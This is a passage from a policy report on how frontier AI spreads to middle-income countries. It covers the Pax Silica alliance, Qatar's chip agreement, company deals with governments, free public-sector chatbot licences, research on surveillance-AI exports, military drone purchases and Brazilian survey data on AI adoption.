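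Members are included mainly for what they can contribute to making AI, such as minerals or factories. Signing does not entitle them to a particular number of chips or to any model. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the initiative aims to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and contrasts this with the abandoned Diffusion Rule.

Membership has not yet guaranteed that access. India, Argentina and El Salvador were all members while they waited for Anthropic's Mythos model, and the new chip rule applies to Singapore, a high-income founding member.

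The initiative has produced some specific projects. The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026) describes $50 million in American aid for an AI logistics platform in Panama, a high-income country, and an "economic security zone" in the Philippines to attract industrial investment. Panama's platform has reached the financing stage. The Philippine zone could bring jobs and factories but would spread AI use only indirectly.

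In August the State Department added a scheme to speed up trade in AI-related goods among allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Three months later, India, the United States and eight other countries signed another declaration, agreeing to treat the security of AI supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Like the original, it is a statement of intent.

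### What Qatar's agreement contains

Qatar, a high-income country, has a much more specific deal. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says the United States has agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. Buyers must control who can enter the buildings or use the chips remotely, and must check their customers' identities. The Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

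Unlike the Pax Silica declaration, the agreement specifies a quantity, an end date, types of recipient, conditions and an inspector. It has reached the licence stage, or at least produced a firm promise of licences. It allows "up to" 300,000 chips, so Qatar could receive far fewer. The announcement also does not say what Qatar could do if a later US government withheld the licences.

Qatar has about 3 million people, so the full amount would be one chip for every ten residents. India's public programme had about 38,000 chips in late 2025, or one for every 38,000 people. Indian companies own other chips, but the difference is still very large. If all of Qatar's chips were H200s, they would need around 390 MW of power, and newer chips would need more.

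Few middle-income countries could negotiate such terms. The Commerce Department values the exports at tens of billions of dollars, and the deal followed a broader economic agreement in May 2025 that included Qatari investment in the United States. Even with that much money to offer, Qatar took 18 months to get from the broad agreement to a specific number of chips.

### When companies deal directly with governments

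AI companies also negotiate directly with governments. OpenAI started a programme called OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, offering to help governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local needs. Its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a high-income country that could offer money and energy in return.

The programme's results in middle-income countries have been more varied. In October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Argentina that could use up to 500 MW and cost up to $25 billion. OpenAI was to be a likely customer for the computing power, so its signature did not mean that anyone had provided the $25 billion. The Argentine government could publicise a huge investment while the project was still at the first stage.

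An agreement with Kazakhstan was smaller but much closer to actual use. It covered 165,000 licences for ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities, paid for by the Kazakh financial group Freedom Holding. Teachers can use it without waiting for a data centre. But a licence only gives a teacher the right to an account, so the number of teachers still using it after a term would be a better measure of success than the number of licences.

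These partnerships can move faster than agreements between governments because the company controls the product. They also give that company an early advantage in the market. A teacher who prepares a year's lessons in ChatGPT has some reason to stay with it, and a ministry that has trained thousands of teachers to use it has a stronger one.

### What China offers

China's offers combine infrastructure, training and new international bodies. Its companies sell data centres, phone networks and cloud services, often with loans from Chinese state banks. Just Security expects China to offer whatever chips it can spare alongside this infrastructure and state support, which American firms struggle to match. American lenders such as the Export-Import Bank also tie financing to purchases from American companies.

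Promises to supply chips are the weak point of these agreements. A Malaysian deputy minister withdrew her announcement of a Huawei chip project in May 2025. The trade ministry then said the project was private and had no government backing, and Huawei said it had not sold any of the chips in Malaysia. So the project, which headlines had described as a national rollout, did not have even a firm statement of intent behind it.

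Training is easier to deliver. In September 2024 China announced a plan to help developing countries build AI skills, which included ten training programmes by the end of 2025. Courses can be useful even if no Chinese equipment follows, and they suit countries where skilled people are scarce. But the number of courses or certificates, like the number of software licences, is a poor measure of success. A better one would be whether the officials and engineers who attended went on to build or manage AI systems at home.

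China has also set up forums for governments. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and by August 2026 GPPi was writing about its launch. Southeast Asian countries can work with a China–ASEAN centre for AI applications in the southern Chinese city of Nanning. Governments without a seat at rich countries' meetings may value a say in technical standards. Like Pax Silica, these bodies do not supply computing power by themselves.

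China's open-weight models, its most widely used AI export, require no government agreement. A Kenyan student can download the same model files as a Kenyan ministry that has signed a cooperation agreement with China. Such agreements matter more for loans, machines and training.

### Three deals after the announcement

Two projects in Kenya and one in Indonesia show how differently such deals can turn out.

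In April 2019, during a Belt and Road summit in Beijing, Kenya agreed that Huawei would build a national data centre and related systems at Konza, a planned technology city south-east of Nairobi. A Chinese loan was to cover the price of 17.5 billion shillings (about $173 million). The data centre was financed and built, and it now offers cloud services to government agencies and businesses. However, it is an ordinary government data centre that predates ChatGPT and was never meant to run frontier models on a large scale.

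The second Kenyan project was more ambitious. In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion package that included a data centre at Olkaria, where Kenya produces geothermal power. The data centre was to host an East African cloud region within two years of the final contracts. By the end of 2025, Microsoft still had no cloud region in Kenya.

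Electricity is an obvious difficulty. The plan was for the data centre to start at 100 MW and eventually reach 1,000 MW, but Kenya's peak demand is only around 2,400 MW. At full size, the data centre would need about two-fifths as much power as the rest of the country. Even the first 100 MW would be a large new load on the grid.

Microsoft's plans in Indonesia have produced more. The company first announced an Indonesian cloud region in February 2021. In April 2024, after its chief executive met President Joko Widodo, it promised to invest $1.7 billion over four years and train 840,000 people in AI skills. The region opened in May 2025, about a year after that promise but more than four years after the first announcement. Its early customers included Indonesian banks and energy companies.

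| Deal | Announced | Latest confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's data centre at Konza, Kenya | April 2019 | Running, for ordinary cloud services |
| Microsoft and G42's data centre at Olkaria, Kenya | May 2024 | Promised financing; no cloud region by the end of 2025 |
| Microsoft's cloud region in Indonesia | February 2021 | Running since May 2025, with local customers |

Three deals are too few to say whether Chinese or American partners deliver more reliably. Konza started five years before Olkaria and was far smaller. The two finished projects were both fairly small and had an identifiable payer, a lender in one case and Microsoft in the other. Olkaria depended on several parties and a large new supply of power.

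None of the three shows how many people use frontier AI as a result. An Indonesian company could already reach Microsoft's models through data centres abroad. Local data centres let it keep data in the country and may speed up the service, which could matter a lot to a bank but little to a student using a chatbot.

### Align, hedge or bargain

Countries that cannot build frontier AI must decide how closely to tie themselves to one that can. The London think tank Chatham House sets out four strategies for "middle powers", countries with some influence but no prospect of matching the United States or China.

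| Strategy | What a country does | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes hard to replace in one part of the AI supply chain | The chosen technology may become obsolete |
| Align | Commits to one power's technology in return for access | Loses out if that power's priorities change |
| Share | Pools money and bargaining power with other countries | Members have to trust one another and agree |
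| Hedge | Combines suppliers from several countries | Needs skilled staff and may annoy every supplier's government |

Most of Chatham House's examples are high-income, such as the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates and Japan, so the strategies do not transfer directly to middle-income countries. A hospital system in Kenya, for example, may not have the engineers to combine American cloud services with a Chinese model. But some middle-income countries have specialised strengths. Malaysia packages and tests about 13% of the world's chips, and the Philippines has nickel and a large electronics industry.

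In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht argues for moving closer to the United States. He assumes that AI will keep improving rapidly and transform the economy, and that American developers will collect most of the gains. If so, countries without frontier AI could remain comfortable by today's standards and still lose nearly all their economic and political influence.

The argument is that American developers have growing reasons to ration their best models. Foreign customers might copy or misuse them, and there may not be enough computing power for everyone. Even a two-month delay in access could put those customers at a disadvantage where AI systems compete directly. A bank's defences, for example, have to match the attackers' tools, so defences that were good enough last year may not be now.

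Leicht thinks national self-sufficiency, the most tempting response, would make things worse. A government that makes its companies use a weaker domestic model raises their costs. Those companies then need protection from foreign competitors too, and the protected part of the economy keeps growing. Leicht instead recommends accepting heavy dependence and bargaining for reliable access, for example by offering land, power or money for American data centres. In Leicht's view, the United States would find it hard to break such a deal because it would lose computing power it had already paid for.

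The warning applies mainly to richer middle powers. Leicht notes that low- and middle-income countries face a harder task in many ways, but have fewer valuable assets to waste on the wrong strategy.

Chatham House agrees that full independence is unrealistic, but it is more worried about the terms of dependence. It recommends that countries get written guarantees of access that state when either side may suspend them, and keep enough expertise to leave the arrangement. The US order against Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 supports this advice, because companies in friendly countries lost access along with everyone else.

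Malaysia's experience also suggests that hosting data centres is not enough to secure access to computing power, since its own companies now need a licence to buy the chips. Malaysia mostly sold sites and electricity without asking for computing power in return. Leicht proposes a stricter deal, in which the host receives access in exchange for the site.

How much a country should offer for access to the frontier also depends on how far behind the alternatives are. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the frontier. Leicht expected Chinese companies to pull back from releasing such models, but Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. If these releases continue, a country with the machines to run the models can wait a few months and get most of what it was bargaining for. If they stop, Leicht's case becomes much stronger.

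The best choice therefore differs from country to country. India and Brazil have markets large enough for several suppliers to compete over, so committing to one would weaken their bargaining position. The American offer has separate layers, so a buyer can hedge more easily by using an American cloud service and still running a Chinese or domestic model elsewhere. Kenya has less bargaining power by itself and might get better prices by buying jointly with its neighbours. Kazakhstan has joined Pax Silica but borders both Russia and China, so depending on Washington alone would be risky.

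A country with land and power to offer could ask for a share of the computing capacity built there. Suppose Malaysia let an American company build a 100 MW data centre in Johor on condition that it set aside 5% of the capacity for Malaysian universities and start-ups, at cost. Those 5 MW would run about 3,800 H200s, a tenth as many chips as India's public programme had in late 2025. If Malaysia asked for too much, the company could build in Thailand or Indonesia instead, unless the three governments agreed to make the same demand.

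## What procurement records show about state buyers

A government can also bring AI into a country by buying it for its own offices, schools and police. Most governments have to publish tenders and account for their spending. The public record is fairly good for cameras and aircraft but thin for frontier models, which suppliers have often given to governments at no charge.

### Why the state often buys first

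Few customers in a mid-sized market are large enough to justify a foreign AI company opening a local office. A bank might want 5,000 licences, but an education ministry can order 100,000 at once. Ministries also have a lot of routine paperwork and can pay a foreign invoice more easily than a small firm can. The state is practically the only customer for police and military systems.

A single state deal can be large relative to the number of people in a country who use AI. Malaysia's government has offered Google's Gemini to up to 445,000 public officers, and Kazakhstan has 165,000 ChatGPT Edu licences for teachers. Microsoft's estimates imply about 5.5 million AI users in Malaysia and 2.1 million in Kazakhstan. Each deal therefore covers a number of people equal to about 8% of the country's AI users, although many of them probably used AI already.

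The way a government buys affects how soon it gets the product and how much the public learns.

| Route | How it works | Typical speed | What the public usually learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open tender | The agency publishes its requirements and companies compete | Months, or longer if a losing bidder sues | The requirements, the winner and the price |
| Direct award | The agency picks a supplier without competition | Weeks to months | The supplier's name, and sometimes the price |
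| Vendor loan | The supplier, or a bank in its home country, lends the money | Faster than waiting for a budget | Often little about the loan's terms |
| Military sale | The armed forces buy from a foreign company or government | Often years | Depends on the seller's country; the US government publishes large proposed sales |

Some governments avoid the trade-off between speed and disclosure with a framework contract, which sets terms once for many agencies. California, in a high-income country, finalised one with OpenAI on 1 December 2026. *OpenAI Signs Statewide Deal to Bring ChatGPT Enterprise to California's Public Servants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agencies pay no monthly fee per user and half the normal price for usage, have no minimum order, and need no new tender. *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the state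 had made a similar deal for Claude months earlier. Its agencies can therefore choose between two suppliers on known terms.

Procurement law mostly applies when a government spends money. A supplier that charges nothing may therefore avoid a tender altogether.

### Licences that cost ministries little or nothing

Some of the largest public-sector deals for frontier models in middle-income countries since 2025 are hardly purchases at all.

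| Country | Product | Announced scale | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Google's Gemini | Up to 445,000 public officers | No extra charge until at least 2028 |
| Kazakhstan | OpenAI's ChatGPT Edu | 165,000 licences a year for three years | Freedom Holding, a private financial group |
| India | OpenAI's ChatGPT | About 500,000 licences for teachers and students | OpenAI |
| El Salvador | xAI's Grok | More than 1 million pupils over two years | No price announced |

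Malaysia began a pilot of Google's Gemini chatbot with 270 officers in December 2024 and opened the scheme to the whole public service on 5 February 2025. The rollout could happen this quickly because many civil servants already used Google Workspace, Google's package of email and office software, and Gemini could be added to it. TechNave's *Google Malaysia and Malaysia's Ministry of Digital announces 2nd phase* reports that the government pays nothing extra. A rival would have had to offer a better chatbot and also persuade civil servants to stop using the programs they worked in.

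Google Cloud's *445,000 Public Officers in Malaysia to Benefit from Generative AI* (2025) says that 97% of the pilot's 270 participants saved time, at 3.25 hours a week each, and that 91% thought AI had improved the quality of their work. If all 445,000 officers saved as much, the total would equal the hours of about 36,000 full-time jobs. But the figures come from the seller, rely partly on self-reports, and have no comparison group. The participants may also have been keener to use AI than the average civil servant.

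Later figures suggest a slower start. Between August 2025 and November 2026, 6,691 civil servants (1.5% of the 445,000) attended 81 workshops, according to Astro Awani's *6,691 penjawat awam sertai 81 bengkel AI@Work sejak Ogos 2025* (2026). The number of users could be far higher, because the scheme relies on attendees to teach their colleagues and people can use a chatbot without attending a workshop. The digital minister said the government also judges the programme by time saved, productivity and the quality of public services.

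Kazakhstan's agreement shows how a government can get frontier AI without budgeting for it. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and OpenAI sign Memorandum of understanding to advance ai-powered education* lists the signatories as two ministries, the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom, Freedom Holding and OpenAI, but gives no price. According to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Moves Early on AI in Education Through OpenAI Partnership*, 100,000 of the 165,000 licences are for teachers in preschools, schools and vocational colleges, 62,800 are for university teachers and administrators, and 2,200 are for members of a technology hub.

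By June 2026 the science ministry reported that all 165,000 licences had gone out, according to Forbes.kz's *OpenAI запустила в Казахстане масштабный проект* (2026). The ministry listed students and researchers among the recipients, although the original plan was mainly for teachers. A presidential decree in May had set deadlines of 1 July for a national plan for AI in schools and 1 August for preparing pilot schools and their internet connections. In August President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said the government had failed to carry out the decree properly before the new school year, calling this "a major shortcoming" (The Times of Central Asia's *AI in Education*).

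### What a free licence is worth

Without a published price, outsiders can only guess what Freedom Holding pays. Two prices from the United States, a high-income country, differ widely. The normal licence fee for US government users is $15 a month, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. The University of California pays $1.2 million a year, or about $2 per person, to offer ChatGPT Edu to about 565,000 students and staff, as Faisal (2026) reports in *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex*.

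- At the normal government fee: 165,000 × $15 × 12 = $29.7 million a year
- At the University of California's rate: 165,000 × $2.12 = about $350,000 a year

The first figure is 85 times the second, although the products are not identical and the government fee excludes usage charges. Even so, a ministry that does not know what other public bodies pay is in a weak position to negotiate.

State buyers will need to negotiate eventually, because introductory prices end. In August 2025 OpenAI began offering ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 a year. Google and xAI undercut it with prices of $0.42 to $0.47, and Microsoft offered its Copilot chatbot free for a year. *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로* (정, 2026) reports that OpenAI has replaced its $1 pilot with a 27-month contract at half the commercial price. Malaysia's terms run until at least 2028 and Kazakhstan's memorandum covers three years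 from late 2025, so both could face a similar change at about the same time, when switching to a rival product will be harder.

Procurement records probably understate how much frontier AI governments use, because some purchases may not be recorded as AI. A ministry that uses an AI model through its cloud provider may record the cost as cloud computing, and a finance officer who renews an office-software contract may not list AI separately.

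### How researchers counted surveillance deals

The most systematic evidence on state buyers concerns older and narrower AI. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers international sales of surveillance systems, mainly facial recognition, from 2008 to 2021. These systems match faces or track vehicles, but they cannot write a letter or answer a question. Nearly all the sales predate ChatGPT.

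Customs statistics have no category for AI, so the researchers built their own list of deals:

1. They started with about 1,300 sources cited in a 2019 report on AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and confirmed 313 deals.
2. They searched the websites of every company in that report, along with news about them. This produced another 15,351 sources and raised the total to 1,377 deals.
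3. To avoid relying on companies that Carnegie had singled out, they searched for deals by 2,878 surveillance-AI companies listed in a financial database. The final total was 1,636 deals, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones.

Software extracted the countries, companies and dates from each source, and a person then checked every deal. Most of the analysis covers only the 100 largest economies. Among these, China had 238 export deals with 83 countries, and the United States had 211 with 57. Together they accounted for 30% of all deals, so companies elsewhere, including many in Germany, made most of the sales.

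China exports a lot of everything, so a large number of deals does not by itself show a special strength in surveillance. The researchers compared its surveillance exports with trade in other frontier technologies, such as robots and drones:

Trade link = b0 + b1 × China + b2 × AI + b3 × (China × AI) + controls

The trade link is 1 if one country sells a given technology to another, and 0 otherwise. "China" is 1 if the exporter is China, and "AI" is 1 if the technology is surveillance AI. The controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. The coefficient b3 measures how much larger China's advantage over other exporters is in surveillance AI than in the other technologies. Its value was 0.474, or 47 percentage points.

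That comparison sets company announcements beside customs records, and the two sources may miss different kinds of trade. American companies might have been less likely to announce sales to autocracies, so the researchers repeated the analysis without American exports and found similar results. They suggest that China's advantage comes from police contracts. In earlier work, they found that contracts with Chinese police gave companies access to camera footage for training AI, and that companies that won them became more likely to export.

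### Which governments bought, and when

Beraja and colleagues divided importing countries by their score on Polity, an index of how democratic a country's institutions are. They counted countries that scored 7 or more as mature democracies and the rest as weak democracies or autocracies. Both groups included middle-income countries. Late in the study period, India, Brazil and Indonesia scored above 7, while Kazakhstan and Viet Nam scored below zero.

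| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI in total, partly because they are richer. Relative to their imports of other frontier technologies, weak democracies and autocracies bought slightly more, by about 3 percentage points. The two groups differed more clearly in how much they bought from China, which supplied about 26% of deals in weak democracies and autocracies but only 9% in mature democracies. Chinese aid did not explain this pattern, and American exports were not similarly skewed towards autocracies.

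The timing of imports is the strongest hint of buyers' motives. Weak democracies and autocracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years with a large rise (one standard deviation) in protests and other unrest. No such pattern appeared in mature democracies, in imports of American surveillance AI or in imports of other Chinese frontier technology, but it did appear in imports of Chinese weapons. The estimates are imprecise. The basic one falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and those that adjust for national trends barely reach it.

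Countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest had larger declines in the quality of their elections. The study cannot show that the technology weakened democracy, and Beraja and colleagues think the imports and the declines may both result from a government's decision to tighten control. Imports from the United States were associated with a similar decline, although that estimate is less certain. One of 21 countries with high imports during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 with low imports. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that unusual about one time in five.

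A deal in the data doesn't prove that a system worked or that police misused it. The data include the value of only about 5% of the contracts. Some deals have little to do with watching crowds. For example, an Israeli company sold software that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

China's lead in surveillance exports does not seem to extend to chatbots for civil servants. American companies supply all four of the large licence deals described above. Chinese open-weight models are widely downloaded, but a ministry that downloads one leaves no purchase record, so the comparison may overstate the American companies' lead.

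The explanation for China's lead in facial recognition only partly applies to language models. Footage from police cameras is valuable for training facial recognition but much less useful for training a language model, which learns mostly from text. A large state customer can still help a young AI company of any kind by paying for its early products.

Too few deals have been documented to test yet whether autocracies are especially keen to buy general-purpose models. Kazakhstan scores low on Polity and was an early buyer, but so many countries at all levels of democracy are adopting chatbots that one example is little evidence of a pattern. It will also be harder to infer a buyer's purpose from a chatbot licence than from a network of street cameras, which is plainly a surveillance system. The same licence could help an official answer letters from pensioners or sort through files on journalists.

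Company policies may matter more for general-purpose models than they did for cameras. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can watch for forbidden uses and close accounts, while a camera maker may have no such control after delivery. Of the 23 American companies in the surveillance data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced limits on sales to authoritarian governments, police departments or governments in general.

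### Police cameras in Nairobi and São Paulo

In 2014 Kenya's government chose the mobile operator Safaricom, without an open tender, to build a police communications and surveillance system in Nairobi and Mombasa for about 15 billion shillings. Safaricom financed the work, expecting the government to repay it over several years, and Huawei supplied the equipment. A parliamentary committee halted the deal over the lack of competition but later let it go ahead.

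Huawei said that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the areas the system covered. In 2019, the think tank CSIS pointed out that Kenya's police had reported a much smaller fall in Nairobi for 2015 and a rise in Mombasa. The record therefore confirms who bought and sold the cameras, but not the reduction in crime that was used to justify the price.

São Paulo used an open tender for Smart Sampa, a network of 20,000 cameras with facial recognition. The first version of the tender, published in late 2022, required software that could track people by characteristics including skin colour. Civil-rights groups objected before the city signed a contract, and the city removed the requirement. The municipal audit court and a judge each delayed the process. In August 2023 the city signed with a consortium for nearly R$10 million a month.

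São Paulo's process took about nine months. Kenya's direct award also took several months once parliament intervened, so avoiding a tender saved less time than its supporters might have expected. São Paulo's process also let residents debate what the system should do while it was still easy to change.

### Drones and military software

Middle-income countries also buy military equipment that its makers describe as AI-enabled.

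| Recipient | Supplier | Order | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2024 | General Atomics (United States) | 31 MQ-9B drones, estimated at up to $3.99 billion | Sale through the US government |
| Indonesia, 2025 | Baykar (Türkiye) | 60 TB3 and nine Akinci drones | Agreement with an Indonesian company, including local production |
| Ukraine, 2025 | Auterion (United States and Germany) | 33,000 AI guidance kits for drones, about $50 million | Contract paid for by the US Defense Department |

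India's purchase has the fullest record because the US government has to notify Congress of large arms sales and publishes the notices. The February 2024 notice for India listed the aircraft, missiles, sensors and estimated cost. It did not specify how much of the software used AI, so it confirms a very large drone purchase but provides little evidence about the spread of AI. Indonesia's order has the same problem. Baykar advertises AI features for the Akinci, but the number of aircraft ordered does not show which features Indonesia gets.

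Türkiye is an upper-middle-income country, and its drone maker Baykar has export contracts with more than 30 countries. Military AI can therefore spread between middle-income countries without passing through the United States or China, although Turkish drones still contain some foreign parts.

Ukraine, another upper-middle-income country, often receives equipment that a foreign government has bought for it, so its own procurement records cover only some of what it uses. Decision-support software, which combines information from many sources to help commanders choose what to do, is even harder to trace. The American company Palantir has provided such software to Ukraine since 2022, at first for free. In 2023 its chief executive said Palantir was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, but outsiders have no public contract or data to check this claim against.

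### Whether state buying spreads skills

Supporters of state purchases argue that these purchases speed up diffusion by creating both demand and skills. A teacher in a Kazakh village is unlikely to pay $20 a month for ChatGPT, but may try a free account provided by the government, and could then show colleagues and parents how to use it. Bulk contracts also spare users the trouble of paying a foreign company online. If Comin and Ding are right that a lack of skills holds back poorer countries, a government that teaches hundreds of thousands of employees to use AI could also help firms, since some of those employees will later work in the private sector.

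Kazakhstan is also paying for deeper training. Its new AI university planned to admit 400 undergraduates in 2026, 308 of them on state grants, along with 100 master's students and 100 employees of the sovereign wealth fund (The Times of Central Asia's *AI Education*). That is a small group for a country of 21 million, but they may be able to adapt AI systems as well as use them.

So far, there is better evidence that governments have supplied AI tools than that people have the skills to use them. Malaysia and Kazakhstan have announced how many people can use their chatbots, but not how many do so each week. OpenAI has reported use in the United States, a high-income country, where it says more than a million public employees use ChatGPT. Malaysia's most senior civil servant has warned that spending on technology does not automatically raise productivity, and said that AI produces results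 only with skills, good data, sound governance and a willingness to change how people work (Astro Awani's *AI sektor awam mesti pacu produktiviti, bukan sekadar tingkat kadar penggunaan teknologi* (2026)).

Procurement also affects whose skills improve. Chinese police contracts helped Chinese companies develop products they could later export. When Malaysia adopts Gemini, civil servants learn to use it, but Google gains experience building for a government. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* proposes that governments use procurement to support technology in local and indigenous languages. A ministry could, for example, require a foreign supplier to work with a local company on Kazakh teaching materials. Ministries can impose such conditions more easily when they are paying, so accepting free licences has a hidden drawback.

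### Whether it concentrates power

A ruler who wants to watch opponents has always needed people to do it, and some of them may refuse, talk to the press or change sides. AI could do much of that work, so fewer people would have to cooperate. In a country with strong courts and an independent legislature, judges can demand warrants and legislators can cut off funding. Critics fear that where these institutions are weak, a state purchase of AI mainly strengthens whoever already controls the government.

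Some AI risk researchers expect this danger to appear first in countries that buy frontier AI, because a supplier's protections at home may not apply abroad. In its dispute with the US Department of War over mass surveillance, Anthropic insisted on a protection for Americans that did not extend to people in other countries.

The Wall Street Journal's 2019 reporting is more direct evidence than the trade data. It found that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda, a low-income country, and Zambia, then a lower-middle-income country, spy on political opponents. Huawei denied it. Modern Diplomacy uses a hypothetical example to show how a contract can weaken oversight without anyone spying. A city buys cameras and predictive software on credit, and when residents ask about false matches, officials reply that the code is a trade secret. Challenging the supplier could put the loan and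 future updates at risk. Each element of the example is common in technology contracts.

El Salvador may become an important test for general-purpose models. The president's party holds 54 of the 60 seats in the legislature, and the government plans to put one company's chatbot in more than 5,000 public schools. Nobody has shown that the government has tried to influence what the chatbot tells pupils about politics, but few institutions in the country could stop it if it did.

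A common reply to critics is that institutions matter more than technology. Mature democracies also import Chinese surveillance AI, and Beraja and colleagues found no lasting decline in the quality of their elections. Governments abused power long before AI, and those that can't buy facial recognition can still buy weapons and ordinary phone-tapping equipment. This is a good argument against blaming the software alone, but it does little to reassure people in countries with weak institutions, which are the countries the critics are worried about.

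AI can also strengthen the bodies that oversee governments. Brazil's federal audit court has for years used a program called Alice to scan public tenders for signs of irregularities, and has built its own chatbot on OpenAI's models. A legislature with a small staff could use a frontier model to read a thousand-page budget. These tools only help if the government has to release the documents and the auditors are free to act on what they find.

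Both exporting and importing countries can regulate these sales. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) compare surveillance AI to pollution, because it can harm people who had no part in the sale, and argue for trade rules that would still allow its useful applications. Importing countries can publish contracts, require independent tests and refuse trade-secret clauses for systems that affect people's rights. But a legislature has to be fairly strong to impose such conditions on its own police, so these conditions are least likely in the countries where people most need them. Export rules could partly make up for this with cameras and hosted models, but not with an open-weight model that the police have already downloaded.

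## What surveys and field experiments show about who adopts and who gains

Surveys of households and firms provide evidence on who uses AI, and field experiments provide evidence on whether it helps them. Counts of chatbot licences in Malaysia and Kazakhstan are not enough to establish either.

### Rich and poor users in Brazil

Between March and August 2025, interviewers visited homes across Brazil and questioned 24,535 people aged 10 or over for an unusually detailed survey of AI use. *50 million Brazilians already use AI* (2025), a release from Cetic.br, the research centre that runs the survey, reports that 32% of internet users had used generative AI. Interviewers asked people whether they had used it and in which areas of life, according to Cetic.br's fieldwork report.

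| Internet users in Brazil, 2025 | Share who had used generative AI |
|---|---|
| Class A (the richest households) | 69% |
| Classes D and E (the poorest) | 16% |
| Higher education | 59% |
| Elementary education | 17% |

In Brazil, internet users in class A were more than four times as likely to have used AI as those in classes D and E. Microsoft estimates that the share of people who use AI is less than twice as high in the Global North as in the Global South. The Brazilian gap is larger partly because it compares a small elite with the poorest households, while Microsoft compares averages for whole regions. Even so, the national average is a poor guide to AI use among most Brazilians.

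The gap is wider still in how often people use AI. Cetic.br's *Usuários de ferramenta de inteligência artificial, por frequência de uso* covers AI users aged 16 or over. Among those with higher education, 38% used AI every day or almost every day, compared with 20% of those with elementary education. Combining the two sets of figures gives a rough share of all internet users who use AI daily:

- Higher education: 59% × 38% = 22%
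- Elementary education: 17% × 20% = 3%

Better-educated internet users were about three and a half times as likely to have tried AI, and six or seven times as likely to use it daily. Among AI users, 33% of men used it daily, compared with 25% of women. Daily use was also more common among AI users in the Southeast, which includes São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro, than among those in the North (31% against 23%).

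### Why surveys find more users than telemetry

The Brazilian survey's figure of 32% is far above Microsoft's 2025 estimate, equivalent to 18.3% of Brazil's internet users. Part of the difference comes from occasional users, because someone who tried a chatbot once can truthfully answer yes to a survey, while Microsoft's estimate is based on a month of computer records. About 78% of Brazilian AI users said they used it at least monthly, and 78% of 32% is 25%. Occasional use could therefore explain about half of the difference.

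Surveys also pick up AI use on phones that Microsoft's method can miss. Some people may report using AI because they think they should be using it, or because they mistake an ordinary search for it. The age ranges also differ, since the survey includes children from age 10.

Cetic.br also runs an online panel, where use of generative AI is much higher than in the face-to-face survey. In the panel, 50% of people who went online only by phone had used generative AI, as had 65% of those with both a phone and a computer (Cetic.br, *Usuários de Internet que usaram ferramenta de IA generativa, por ferramenta utilizada*, 2026). People who answer online questionnaires are probably more comfortable with technology than people an interviewer finds at home, so the face-to-face figure is a better guide to the whole population.

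### Firms and workers

Company surveys tend to miss the businesses least likely to use AI. The World Bank's *How AI travels* describes a June 2025 survey by IFC, the World Bank Group's lender to private companies. About 40% of more than 2,200 companies in over 85 countries reported some use of AI, in their internal operations or in what they sold. But all of them had backing from IFC or from investment funds in its portfolio, so the survey provides little evidence about AI use in businesses such as family-run shops in Jakarta.

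*Adopted Not Embedded* (2026) found widespread AI use among 3,072 women entrepreneurs in 66 low- and middle-income countries, but the sample was not representative, since all of them were online and nearly two-thirds had post-secondary education. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, which used a representative survey, found that about 70% of firms in four high-income countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia) use AI, with only small effects on employment and productivity so far.

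The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds that AI adoption among firms in developing countries has risen rapidly to match the American rate, but that gaps are larger for more complex uses and between small and large firms. Productive firms with good access to markets and a history of innovation are the most likely to adopt AI and to use it in sophisticated ways. This fits Comin's argument that experience with earlier technologies makes the next one easier to use.

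The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* finds that AI use is also concentrated by occupation, with two groups of occupations accounting for nearly three-quarters of use in middle-income countries, a larger share than in high-income ones. In many middle-income countries, more than half of teachers say they already use AI.

Some workers could also lose from AI. The ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, warned in a joint paper with the World Bank that disruption may reach developing countries before the productivity gains do. Office workers whose jobs AI can do are often already online, while workers it could help may lack the connection or equipment to use it. But so far, the World Bank finds that ChatGPT has displaced many more jobs in high-income countries than in poorer ones.

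### What an experiment can isolate

People who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. If Kenyan traders who use ChatGPT earn more than others, it may be because they were better educated to begin with. A randomised trial avoids this problem by deciding by lottery who gets the tool. With enough participants, the two groups should be similar in every other way, so a later difference between them probably comes from what the lottery winners received.

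Winners usually receive more than software, and this affects what a trial can show. Three trials in lower-middle-income countries cover very different arrangements.

| Participants | Model | What the lottery winners received |
|---|---|---|
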